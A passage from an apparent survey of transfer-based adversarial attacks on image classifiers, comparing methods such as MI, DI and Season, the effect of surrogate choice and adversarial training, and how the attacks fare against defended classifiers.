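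The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that Inception-v3 extracts from a set of altered images with those from the originals, gives the opposite order. DI scores 66.1 and MI scores 47.6, where higher is worse. But Inception-v3 is also one of the targets, and DI fools it more often than MI does. An attack that transfers well to Inception-v3 will tend to disturb its features, so FID partly measures the attack's success instead of its visibility.

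Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples to judge 3,000 pairs of altered images. The students judged images from attacks that train a generator network to be the worst in quality, in line with most of the automatic measures. Attacks can also leave traces that a classifier can detect. A ResNet18 trained to identify which of 24 attacks had made an image was right 60.4% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. PI and the augmentation attacks were among the hardest to identify.

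### Other faults in published comparisons

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks that work without access to the target's weights in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). They object to the usual practice of giving every attack the same number of iterations, because an attacker concerned about computing resources has limited time, and one who isn't would run the attack until it stopped improving.

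In targeted attacks against DenseNet201 with 100 iterations each, a combination of MI and DI did slightly worse than SMI, which applies the idea of momentum across space. But the combination ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both attacks got 30 minutes per batch of images. With enough iterations, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than Admix took to finish 40 iterations.

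Suya and colleagues prefer running time to gradient counts because time includes everything the attack does. They acknowledge that running time depends on hardware, but it also depends on the quality of the code. Reporting both measures would be easy and would make up for most of the weaknesses of each.

In the same experiments, results on the surrogates were a poor guide to when to stop an attack. The attacks fooled the surrogates on practically every image almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. The surrogates' loss went on improving after success on the target had levelled off. A researcher who checks the target after every iteration and reports the best result is using information that a transfer attacker doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues did a much milder form of this when they chose one number of iterations for a whole family from curves measured on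 the targets.

A test that is too easy or too hard can also make the difference between methods look small. On VGG-19 with the full budget, DI and TI both succeed more than 96% of the time and are three points apart. With half the budget, the gap grows to almost eight points (92.6% against 84.8%). On the vision transformer, however, halving the budget shrinks the gap from 2.4 points to 1.4, because neither attack works very often. Suya and colleagues recommend including smaller budgets, targeted attacks and adversarially trained targets, and found that the ranking of attacks can change in these settings.

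Some comparisons give the new attack more information than the old one. In an example from Suya and colleagues, both attacks query the target. ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogates, needed 1,242 queries on average, while the older Square Attack, which had no surrogates, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates and used them in the simplest way, trying transferred images first and querying further only for those that failed. Its average fell to 117 queries, about a tenth of what ODS-RGF needed.

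Wang and colleagues also identify two practical faults in comparisons. First, some studies test altered images as unrounded decimal numbers, although a saved image file can hold only whole levels from 0 to 255. With steps of 1.6 levels, most pixels end up between levels, and rounding moves each by up to half a level. They recommend saving the images before testing them. Second, the same network name can refer to different weights. Torchvision, a widely used software library, now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger augmentation, which are more robust than the old ones. Two papers can therefore report results for "ResNet50" using networks that are not equally easy to fool.

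## How much depends on the surrogate network?

Changing the surrogate can matter more than changing the attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, plain PGD with a budget of 16/255 fools a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, on 3.0% of images when the surrogate is a standard ResNet50. The rate rises to 71.4% when the surrogate is an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer that applies attention within local windows. Every network in the comparison classified all 500 test images correctly before the attack.

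### Transfer is not symmetric

An attack that transfers well from network A to network B may transfer poorly from B to A. Wu and colleagues measured transfer in both directions for several pairs of ImageNet networks, using five iterations of I-FGSM and images that all the networks classified correctly.

| Pair | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, VGG-13 | 58.7% | 15.9% |
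| ResNet101, VGG-13 | 41.6% | 10.8% |
| ResNet18, ResNet101 | 43.4% | 57.2% |
| VGG-13, VGG-16 | 90.7% | 91.1% |

They point out that the similarity between two decision boundaries is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain transfer. The same is true of the angle between two gradients. But the damage also depends on the target's gradient size and margin, which differ between the two networks. Under a per-pixel budget, the effect of a transferred change as a fraction of a direct attack's effect can also depend on the direction of transfer. In the three-pixel example, this fraction was 60%. If the two classifiers swap roles, the change becomes (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1) and lowers the other score by 0.25 out of a possible 0.35, which is 71%.

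A fragile target explains only part of VGG-13's results. DenseNet121 misclassifies 49.2% of the images made on ResNet18 but only 15.9% of those made on VGG-13, so VGG-13 seems to be a poor surrogate outside its own family.

Deeper networks also tended to be worse surrogates. The best surrogates against VGG-19 combined high accuracy with few parameters. On MNIST, attacks built on a network with two hidden layers fooled a network with four layers on 48.3% of digits, compared with 29.0% for attacks built on a network with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this, and found exceptions among small ResNets on CIFAR-10.

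### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

Attacks transfer less well between convolutional networks and vision transformers, whichever of the two is the surrogate. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) ran 20 iterations of PGD with a budget of 4/255 in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, using images that both the surrogate and the target had classified correctly.

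| Surrogate | VGG-19 | DenseNet121 | Inception-v3 | ViT-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 43.5% | 50.6% | 36.1% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| ViT-B | 21.8% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 36.4% | 44.6% |

One proposed reason is that convolutional networks rely mostly on local texture, while vision transformers rely more on overall shape. In an image's gradient, texture shows up as high frequencies (values that change from pixel to pixel) and shape as low ones. *Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that the ratio of high- to low-frequency energy in the loss gradient is 1.75 for ResNet50 and 0.88 for ViT-B. An attack on ResNet50 would then use most of its perturbation budget on fine texture that has less effect on a transformer.

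Their method, also called Season, wraps around an existing attack and splits its gradient $g$ in two. A slight Gaussian blur $K$ gives the low-frequency part, and the remainder is the high-frequency part:

$$g^L = K * g, \qquad g^H = g - g^L$$

Season scales both parts to a similar size and keeps a separate running total for each. It leaves the high-frequency part at full strength only on the 15% of pixels to which the surrogate is least sensitive, which are mostly background, and multiplies it by 0.7 elsewhere. Each total produces its own perturbation, $\delta^L$ or $\delta^H$. Season then removes whatever the second has in common with the first:

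$$\hat\delta^H = \delta^H - \frac{\langle \delta^H, \delta^L\rangle}{\|\delta^L\|_2^2}\,\delta^L$$

The method adds $\delta^L$ and $\hat\delta^H$ and clips the sum to the budget. This gives the low frequencies a separate step. In an ordinary attack, both parts share one sign step, and the high frequencies can determine its sign at most pixels.

With ResNet50 as the surrogate, Season raised the average success of eight attacks by 6.6 points. The gain was 16.0 points for SI and 15.5 for TI, but only 1.0 for DI, which was the strongest of the eight without Season. Averaged over the eight attacks, Season added about 7.0 points on the five convolutional targets and 6.1 on the other three (two transformers and a network without convolution or attention), so there is no evidence that it narrowed the gap in success between the two groups. The gains were smaller in a second test with five surrogates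 and two budgets, where Season changed the success of MI and DI by between −0.6 and +3.6 points, or 1.1 on average.

The component tests support the frequency idea more strongly. With MI as the base attack, splitting the gradient raised the success rate on ViT-B from 29.9% to 33.9% and left the rate on ResNet101 almost unchanged. Adding the background weighting and the projection raised the ViT-B rate to 35.1%, so most of the gain on that target came from the split.

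But frequency cannot be the whole explanation. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) used a different formula to measure the share of high frequencies in the gradients of twelve networks. The share was 0.55 for both Swin-B and ResNet50, 0.39 for Inception-v3 and 0.37 for ViT-B. If frequency alone determined transfer, adversarial images made on ResNet50 should fool Swin more often than Inception-v3. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, such images fooled a Swin transformer 22.7% of the time and Inception-v3 36.1% of the time.

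Ma and colleagues changed the surrogate instead. Their method, model alignment, trains the surrogate for one extra pass over the training data to match the predictions of a second network, the witness. Aligning ViT-B with DenseNet121 as the witness raised the attack success rate by 12 to 18 points on every convolutional target. But aligning ResNet50 with ViT-B lowered the success rate on every target, even on a ViT-B, where it fell from 18.9% to 17.7%. Training a convolutional network to match a transformer's predictions evidently does not give it similar gradients.

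Small witness networks worked best. ResNet50's success on VGG-19 rose by 24.4 points with ResNet18 as the witness, but by only 3.6 with the larger ResNet101. Ma and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn many idiosyncratic features, which would also fit the earlier finding about depth.

### Skip connections and the backward pass

ResNet50's skip connections give an attacker something to adjust. With them, block $i$ computes $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_i(z_i)$, where $f_i$ stands for the block's layers. Treating the activations as single numbers and ignoring the final activation function, the gradient through two blocks is

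$$(1 + f_1')(1 + f_2') = 1 + f_1' + f_2' + f_1' f_2'$$

The 1 is the path that uses both shortcuts, and the last term is the path through both sets of layers. The skip gradient method multiplies every $f'$ by a number γ below 1:

$$1 + \gamma f_1' + \gamma f_2' + \gamma^2 f_1' f_2'$$

With γ = 0.5, the path through both sets of layers keeps a quarter of its weight. ResNet50 has 16 such blocks, so the longest paths contribute almost nothing and the gradient comes mainly through the shortcuts. The surrogate's predictions stay the same because the method changes only the backward pass. The method cannot help with a VGG network, which has no shortcuts.

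Linear backpropagation changes a different part of the same calculation. The ordinary backward pass sets the gradient to zero wherever a rectified linear unit had a negative input. Linear backpropagation passes the gradient through some of these units unchanged. The result is no longer the true gradient of the surrogate's loss, but it may be closer to what networks with different active units have in common.

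Zhao and colleagues classify both methods as "surrogate refinement", which rests on the assumption that a smoother surrogate produces more transferable images. Wang, Gao and Xu see both as ways to weaken high-frequency noise, and object that the methods also discard useful texture.

Other improvements to the surrogate can still help when either method is used. Ma and colleagues applied MI with linear backpropagation to an ordinary ResNet50 and to an aligned one, and the adversarial examples from the aligned network transferred 9.7 points better on average. Since both attacks used linear backpropagation, this difference measures the benefit of alignment.

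Skip connections alone don't make a network a good surrogate. Adversarial examples made on Wu and colleagues' VGG networks, which lack skip connections, transferred poorly to other families, but ViT-B has them and its examples also transfer poorly to convolutional networks. Using ResNet50 as the surrogate is partly a convention, but it makes results comparable.

### Several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack combines $Q$ surrogates and maximises the loss of their weighted average output:

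$$\max_{x'} J\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{Q} w_i f_i(x'),\, y\Big)$$

A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network does little against networks that lack it. In Ma and colleagues' tests, perturbations computed on ResNet18 fooled VGG-19 on 58.9% of images, those computed on ResNet50 on 64.9%, and those computed on both together on 75.9%. Against ViT-B, the pair did worse than either alone, at 10.9% compared with 19.2% for ResNet18 and 22.6% for ResNet50. The images were selected separately for each comparison, which may explain some of that drop, but two ResNets clearly do not make up for the lack of a transformer surrogate.

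Each added network requires computing another gradient in every iteration. A single ResNet50 aligned with ResNet18 beat the pair on both targets, at 90.6% and 25.5%, but the alignment requires training.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training chooses weights θ that minimise the loss on the worst allowed perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}} J_\theta(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

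A larger $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ usually makes the network more robust and less accurate on clean images. Jiang and Chen attacked Swin-B using five ResNet50 surrogates that differ only in this training budget, plus a standard ResNet50. They ran ten iterations of MI on each, with and without DI.

| Training budget (levels out of 255) | Effect of adding DI (points) | MI alone | MI with DI |
|---|---|---|---|
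| None (standard) | +13.0 | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5 | −5.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1 | −6.9 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2 | −12.5 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4 | −10.9 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8 | −6.6 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

Training the surrogate against changes of half a level, far too small to see, more than doubles the success of MI. More robustness steadily reduces it. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found in 2021 that a little robustness improves targeted transfer. According to Jiang and Chen, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2024) by Zhang, Hu and colleagues explains the peak as a trade-off. Robust training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but also makes its gradients less similar to those of other networks. The proposed reason for the loss of similarity is that stronger adversarial training amounts to learning from a different distribution of images.

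Measurements of gradient noise by Jiang and Chen allow a rough check. They compare the part of the gradient that stays the same when pixels vary by up to one level with the part that changes at random, and call the ratio of their squared sizes the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If the noise has no preferred direction, the cosine between a single gradient and its stable part is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1+\mathrm{SNR}}}$$

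The standard ResNet50 has an SNR of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.71. The SNR is 68.6 at a training budget of 0.5 and 39.6 at a budget of 4, with a cosine of about 0.99 at both. The jump from 41.2% to 88.4% therefore coincides with the near-disappearance of local noise, but the noise remains negligible during the decline to 62.2%. Something else must cause that decline, and falling gradient similarity is consistent with it. At a training budget of 8 the noise returns, with an SNR of 0.4 and a cosine of 0.53.

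*Defense That Attacks* tests the advantage across architectures, using four small networks as surrogates and eight larger architectures as targets, each with standard and adversarial training ($\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ = 2/255). The attack is MI with integrated gradients, with a budget of 16/255. Integrated gradients replaces each gradient with its average over 20 brightness levels, from black to the full image, multiplied by the pixel values. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

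| Target | Clean images | From standard surrogates | From adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Images from robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of both robust and standard targets by about 51 points. Because robust targets started from a lower accuracy, they lost 80% of their correct answers, while standard targets lost 66%. The paper stresses the 13.2% as evidence that robust networks are especially good at attacking one another, but the difference appears only when the loss is measured as a proportion.

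An adversarially trained surrogate has an advantage of only about six points on standard targets, and a standard surrogate can do better if it is closely related to the target. Images from a standard DenseNet121 reduced a standard DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for images from the adversarially trained DenseNet121. The standard surrogate also does better when EfficientNet-B0 is used to attack EfficientNet-B7 and when ViT-Tiny is used to attack ViT-B. Adversarially training the surrogate is most useful when the attacker knows little about the target's architecture.

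To explain the advantage, *Defense That Attacks* maps which pixels influence each network's prediction. In an ostrich image, the robust DenseNet121 relies on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relies on feather texture and patches of background. These maps illustrate the idea of shared, object-level features but do not show whether disrupting those features causes the transfer.

### When DI makes the attack worse

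DI improves transfer from standard surrogates so reliably that many later attacks include it. In the training-budget table, however, DI reduces transfer from every adversarially trained ResNet50. Jiang and Chen call this the scissors effect, because the success curves for the two kinds of surrogate move apart as the attack applies DI more often.

Their main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, ten iterations of MI, a budget of 16/255 and steps of 2/255. They counted all altered images. Their version of DI shrank the image slightly and padded it back to its original size in every iteration. Both surrogates were ResNet50s, and the four targets were standard networks of other architectures.

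| Target | Standard surrogate: MI | With DI | Adversarially trained surrogate: MI | With DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B | 34.9% | 49.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Swin-B | 40.9% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| Average | 44.0% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 65.7% |

On every target, DI raises the attack success rate of the standard surrogate and lowers that of the robust one. All eight changes are too large to be sampling noise when measured on images the target had classified correctly. With DI, the robust surrogate still leads, at 65.7% to 58.6%. Without DI, it fools ViT-B almost as often as it fools Inception-v3, which was Season's aim.

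In a separate test that varied resizing and shifting independently, resizing lowered attack success from robust surrogates by 9.7 points and shifting lowered it by 2.3. Both raised success from standard surrogates.

Jiang and Chen also added DI to ten attacks, including SIA, BSR and PGN, with Swin-B as the target. DI lowered success from the robust surrogate for all ten attacks and raised it from the standard surrogate for nine. The ten results are not independent, because the attacks share the same images and networks, and only four of the ten changes for each surrogate were clearly different from zero. With ConvNeXt-B as the target, nine of the ten decreases from the robust surrogate were clearly different from zero. The largest decrease, 15.6 points, was for SSM (under the name SSA), the attack that varies wave patterns. Jiang and Chen proposed a reason, tested it with a prediction fixed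 in advance, and found it was wrong.

The ten-attack experiment is a poor guide to how strong the attacks are in absolute terms. It used a different software library from the main test, and MI transferred from the same robust surrogate to Swin-B scored 42.2% in one and 68.6% in the other. Without DI, all ten attacks scored between 21.8% and 25.6% when transferred from the standard ResNet50, although several of them beat MI by a wide margin in the 2026 benchmark.

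### Bias against variance

Jiang and Chen explain the effect as a trade-off between bias and variance. DI computes the gradient on a resized image, which biases it away from the gradient of the actual image, but combining gradients from different random versions reduces variance by cancelling some noise. Standard surrogates have plenty of gradient noise to cancel, while most robust ones have almost none.

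Their simplified model treats the gradient as a stable signal plus random noise and gives the expected alignment with the useful direction:

$$A_{\text{plain}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1+\mathrm{SNR}}}, \qquad A_{\text{DI}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + k/\mathrm{SNR}}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the signal before and after resizing, and $k$ is the share of the noise that remains relative to the signal. Suppose $c = 0.95$ and $k = 0.05$. With an SNR of 1, DI raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.93. With an SNR of 37, it lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95, because the bias costs more than the remaining noise. The two are equal at

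$$\mathrm{SNR}^* = \frac{c^2 - k}{1 - c^2} \approx 8.7$$

They then measured both errors on 15 ImageNet networks, averaging DI's gradient over 20 random versions. In the table, remaining variance is the variance of that average divided by the variance of one ordinary gradient, so a value below 1 means DI removes noise and a value above 1 means it adds noise. Displacement is the distance between DI's gradient and the ordinary gradient, divided by the length of the ordinary gradient.

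| Surrogate | SNR | Remaining variance | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B, standard | 10.1 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained (main test) | 37.3 | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| ConvNeXt, adversarially trained | 815 | 11.4 | 0.71 |
| ResNet50, training budget 8/255 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.95 |

DI reduced the variance on all six standard networks and increased it on eight of the nine robust ones, while the displacement was similar in both groups. This is good evidence for the account at the group level.

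The network in the last row is a counterexample. It is robust but has noisy gradients, so DI should help, yet DI lowered success on Swin-B by 6.6 points. The simplified model also assumes that one fixed linear operation can describe what DI does to a gradient, and the measurements contradict this. The model therefore shows that such a reversal is possible, but it doesn't prove that this mechanism causes it.

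### Predicting whether DI will help

An attacker could use this account to decide whether to use DI. Jiang and Chen measure a surrogate's gradient consistency, which is the average cosine between the gradient at a clean image and the gradients at five neighbours whose pixel values differ from it by at most one level. Their rule is to switch DI off if the average exceeds 0.92.

They fixed the threshold and recorded their predictions before attacking with seven ImageNet surrogates they had not previously used as sources. The rule correctly predicted whether DI would help or hurt for all seven. DI added 9.8 to 23.3 points for the five standard networks and subtracted 2.2 and 0.8 points for the two adversarially trained ones, although the smaller loss could be chance. Checking only whether each network had been adversarially trained would also have given seven correct answers, so the test was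 not very demanding. A second predictor, based on the mathematical model, was right for only two of the seven.

Jiang and Chen report several other failures. On CIFAR-10, the threshold puts two of the four standard networks on the wrong side, although one of these decisions turned out well because DI harmed that network. Applying the rule to each image separately, instead of once per network, lost 7.4 points for ViT-B and 6.4 for ConvNeXt-B. The rule is also wrong for the noisy robust ResNet50 in the table's last row.

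The consistency rule failed most clearly on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. DI changed the success rate there by between −0.1 and +1.5 points, and the rule was right for three of seven surrogates. With stronger resizing, it was right for five. Over 27 combinations of network and dataset, the rule was right 21 times, the same as simply checking how the network was trained. Measuring consistency may still be useful for a downloaded network whose training is unknown, but Jiang and Chen did not test such a case.

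The CIFAR-100 result may be partly due to the targets, which were all robust. On CIFAR-10, DI lowered the success of attacks from one robust surrogate by 6.8 points against a standard VGG-16 but raised it by 0.1 points against a robust target. This limits how widely the paper's main warning applies, that leaving DI on with a robust surrogate makes a defence look stronger than it is. The four ImageNet targets in the main test had no defence, so it remains uncertain how much DI would overstate the robustness of adversarially trained targets. Running the attack both with and without DI avoids the problem.

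### When plain PGD is enough

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares how well PGD and OPS, the strongest augmentation attack in the 2026 benchmark, transfer between four adversarially trained networks of different architectures. With a budget of 4/255, PGD succeeded on 5.8% of images on average and OPS on 5.9%. The paper concludes that robust networks share weaknesses that even a simple attack can exploit.

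To support this, the paper marks each pixel value as one that raises the loss, lowers it or hardly affects it, and compares the resulting maps between networks. Robust networks had similar maps even when their architectures differed, while maps from standard networks had almost nothing in common. A shared architecture alone did not produce transfer. At the same small budget, PGD from a robust ResNet50 fooled a standard ResNet50 on only 5.6% of images, and PGD from the standard network fooled the robust one on 0.4%.

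PGD and OPS tied at a smaller budget, but at 16/255 PGD averaged 37.2% and OPS 48.5%. The difference depended heavily on the surrogate.

| Adversarially trained surrogate | PGD, mean of the other three | OPS, mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 36.9% | 40.0% |
| ViT-B | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| Swin-B | 36.4% | 53.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 37.1% | 58.3% |

OPS adds about three points for ResNet50 and ViT-B, with many times the computation, but 21 points for ConvNeXt-B. The larger gain is hard to explain by noise removal, because the adversarially trained ConvNeXt that Jiang and Chen measured had hardly any gradient noise. Some augmentations must therefore help in another way, perhaps by making the perturbation depend on more parts of the object.

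Against standard targets, a simple attack from a good surrogate can achieve much of what an elaborate attack achieves from a standard one. With the larger budget, PGD from the robust Swin-B fooled ConvNeXt-B on 68.0% of images and ViT-B on 71.4%, while OPS from a standard ResNet50 reached 83.4% and 65.0%. But the robust surrogate needs the larger budget. In Jiang and Chen's tests, MI from their robust ResNet50 beat MI from the standard one by 32 points with a budget of 16/255, but by only 2.4 points with 4/255.

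Elaborate methods are therefore most useful when the attacker has only a standard surrogate, whose noisy gradients need the most correction. With a slightly robust surrogate and the usual budget, PGD or MI is already a strong attack, and a new method should also have to beat it when both use that surrogate.

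## Do the gains hold against defended and deployed classifiers?

A defended classifier often makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs than an undefended one, so its error rate under attack means little without its error rate on ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues report both error rates for ten defences, using adversarial images made on a standard ResNet50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows the percentage of their 5,000 images that each defended classifier gets wrong.

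| Defence | Unaltered images | PGD | MI | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 10.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Pixel deflection | 2.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| HGD (denoiser) | 2.0% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| NRP (purifier) | 9.8% | 78.9% | 49.4% | 81.4% |
| DiffPure (purifier) | 8.3% | 13.1% | 21.4% | 16.1% |
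| Adversarial training | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget | 23.0% | 61.2% | 64.9% | 62.3% |
| PubDef | 4.6% | 48.7% | 60.8% | 85.5% |

### Filters in front of the classifier

The first three defences use input pre-processing, which slightly changes every image before classification to try to destroy the perturbation. Pixel deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes noise. Random resizing and padding is the operation on which DI is based.

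Bit-depth reduction shows why filtering the input doesn't help much. The version tested keeps two bits per colour channel, which leaves four intensity levels, 85 apart. Suppose an attack raises a set of evenly spread pixel values by 16. About 16 in every 85 cross into the next band, and each of those jumps by 85, so the average rise is still about 16. The filter concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels but doesn't reduce its average size. According to Zhao and colleagues, such filters did well in earlier tests because the perturbations were much smaller.

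The 100% for PGD is suspiciously high for a transfer attack, since the same images fool an undefended DenseNet121 only 79.6% of the time. These filters were probably protecting ResNet50, the surrogate. If so, the three rows show that filtering doesn't stop attacks made for the network it protects, but they don't measure how well MI or DI transfers.

HGD is a network trained to remove perturbations. Its training compares a classifier's layer outputs for the cleaned and original images instead of comparing the images pixel by pixel. DI does have an advantage against HGD, with 98.9% compared with 84.5% for PGD.

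### Purifiers and the noise they learned to remove

Purification also cleans the image first, but uses a network to reconstruct it. NRP trains its purifier on images altered by attacks on a network's internal features. DiffPure adds random noise to the image, which should mask the perturbation, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step.

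DiffPure holds up well against the two families of method covered so far. PGD raises its error by 4.8 points over the ordinary 8.3%, DI by 7.8 and MI by 13.1. However, CDA, an attack that trains a generator network to produce perturbations, reaches 62.0%. NRP has the opposite weakness, as CDA succeeds against it only 3.9% of the time, while PI succeeds 93.3% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the defence, since a purifier removes the kind of perturbation it was trained on. Generator networks tend to produce smooth, large-scale patterns, which resemble NRP's training images, while DiffPure is trained on fine random noise and leaves smooth patterns in place. They conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security, although its paper claimed better robustness than adversarial training even against attackers with full access.

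The benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides a good test of this explanation. Their TI attack is MI with a blur applied to the gradient, so the two differ mainly in how smooth the perturbation is. Each fools an undefended VGG-16 on 57.9% of all altered images. Against DiffPure, MI succeeds on 13.3% and TI on 32.3%, as the explanation predicts. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, TI used shifted copies instead of a blur, and it did no better against DiffPure than DI.

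Smoothness can't fully explain these results, though. Another generator attack, GAP, reaches only 16.8% against DiffPure, less than MI. And against NRP, MI succeeds far less often than PI (49.4% against 93.3%), although the two attacks produce similar perturbations. Oddly, a classifier using NRP gets 9.8% of unaltered images wrong but only 2.0% of GAP's. Perhaps a purifier designed to remove perturbations does more damage to images that have none.

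### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights instead of the image. The network in the table was trained on perturbations of up to 8/255, half the budget of the attacks in the test, yet the attacks had almost no effect on it. DI raised its error by 0.7 points, a net 35 images out of 5,000, and PGD lowered it by 0.1. None of the eight stabilisation and augmentation methods raised its error above 22.9%, while the same methods produced errors of 85.7% to 99.0% on undefended DenseNet121.

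The version with feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth the network's internal activations, shows the same pattern.

The test is unfair to the L2 version, which looks much weaker. It was trained on perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 3.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, PGD's perturbations in this experiment have an L2 norm of about 15 and MI's about 22, roughly five and seven times that limit. The network may respond more to the size of such large perturbations than to their direction, which may also explain why MI beats DI here, by 64.9% to 62.3%, although it loses to DI on every undefended target.

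### PubDef, outside its design budget

An attacker without access to the target will probably use a publicly available surrogate, so PubDef trains on images altered to fool a selection of 24 public networks. This narrower aim lets it keep its error on unaltered images to 4.6%, while the adversarially trained networks make four or five times as many mistakes.

PGD fooled PubDef on 48.7% of images, MI on 60.8% and DI on 85.5%. Gradient stabilisation (MI) and input augmentation (DI) therefore both still help against PubDef, in roughly the same order as on undefended networks. DI did better against PubDef than against an undefended Inception-v3 (69.8%) or vision transformer (36.9%). Averaged over the attacks in the study, switching to the vision transformer ranked about fourth when compared with nine of the defences.

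But PubDef is designed for a budget of 4/255, and these attacks used 16/255. If the loss increased linearly with the size of the perturbation, a perturbation four times as large would increase it four times as much. The result shows that PubDef doesn't protect against attacks at four times its intended budget, which no one had claimed it would. Zhao and colleagues also ran their attacks at 8/255, but only on undefended targets, so the experiment doesn't show how well DI would work against PubDef at 4/255.

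### Newer attacks

The attacks above date from 2021 or earlier. Wang and colleagues test many later attacks on five defended classifiers, again with ResNet50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Their fifth defence, randomised smoothing (RS), classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The percentages are out of all 1,000 altered images.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
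|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| DI | 41.4% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| L2T | 48.6% | 85.5% | 39.6% | 80.2% | 42.1% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

OPS, which Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, is clearly the strongest of the stabilisation and augmentation methods. The benchmark's result tables don't list error rates on unaltered images, but I-FGSM transfers so badly that its results can serve as estimates of them. By this estimate, OPS raises error above its ordinary level by about 21 points on the adversarially trained network, 43 on RS, 50 on NRP, 80 on DiffPure and 92 on HGD.

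These are probably underestimates, since I-FGSM must cause some errors of its own. The estimate for NRP could be much too low, because one generator attack in the benchmark fools it on only 15.3% of images. The estimate for the adversarially trained network is probably close, because no untargeted attack in the benchmark scores below 38.4% on it, which suggests that it misclassifies nearly 40% of images even without an attack. If so, OPS fooled it on about a third of the images it normally gets right. MI and DI score within two percentage points of I-FGSM on that network, so the older methods again add almost nothing.

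OPS may do so well against DiffPure partly because it adds random noise to the image while it optimises the perturbation. A perturbation that still works under noise would have a better chance of surviving DiffPure's first stage, and the same argument applies to RS. Nobody has tested this, and some of OPS's lead may also come from extra computation.

Changing the surrogate can work better than OPS on the two hardest defences. DRA retrains ResNet50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class, then attacks with MI. It reaches 70.8% on the adversarially trained network and 85.7% on RS, though OPS does better on the other three defences.

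The two benchmarks give very different results for some of the defences they share. HGD lets through 84.5% of Zhao and colleagues' PGD images but only 5.9% of Wang and colleagues' I-FGSM images, although the two attacks are nearly the same. The number of iterations differs (probably 50 against 10), and the classifier behind the denoiser may differ too. The name of a defence isn't enough to identify the target, just as "ResNet50" isn't enough to identify a set of weights.

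Targeted attacks almost never succeed against the stronger defences. Apart from OPS, no targeted attack in the benchmark exceeds 0.4% on the adversarially trained network or RS. OPS scores 45.2% and 36.3% respectively, but I would treat both figures with suspicion because it reaches only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16, where L2T reaches 80.5%. They look more like success rates for producing any wrong label than for producing the chosen one.

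### The strongest public defences

Most of these tests use a budget of 16/255. Djilani and colleagues argue that 4/255 is a more sensible standard because RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses it. They tested nine transfer attacks and four query-based attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the target's predicted label, including from one wrong label to another.

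The first comparison is between a standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one. The surrogate is a standard WideResNet50, a ResNet50 with wider layers.

| Attack | Standard, 4/255 | Adversarially trained, 4/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Adversarially trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| DI | 71.3% | 1.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
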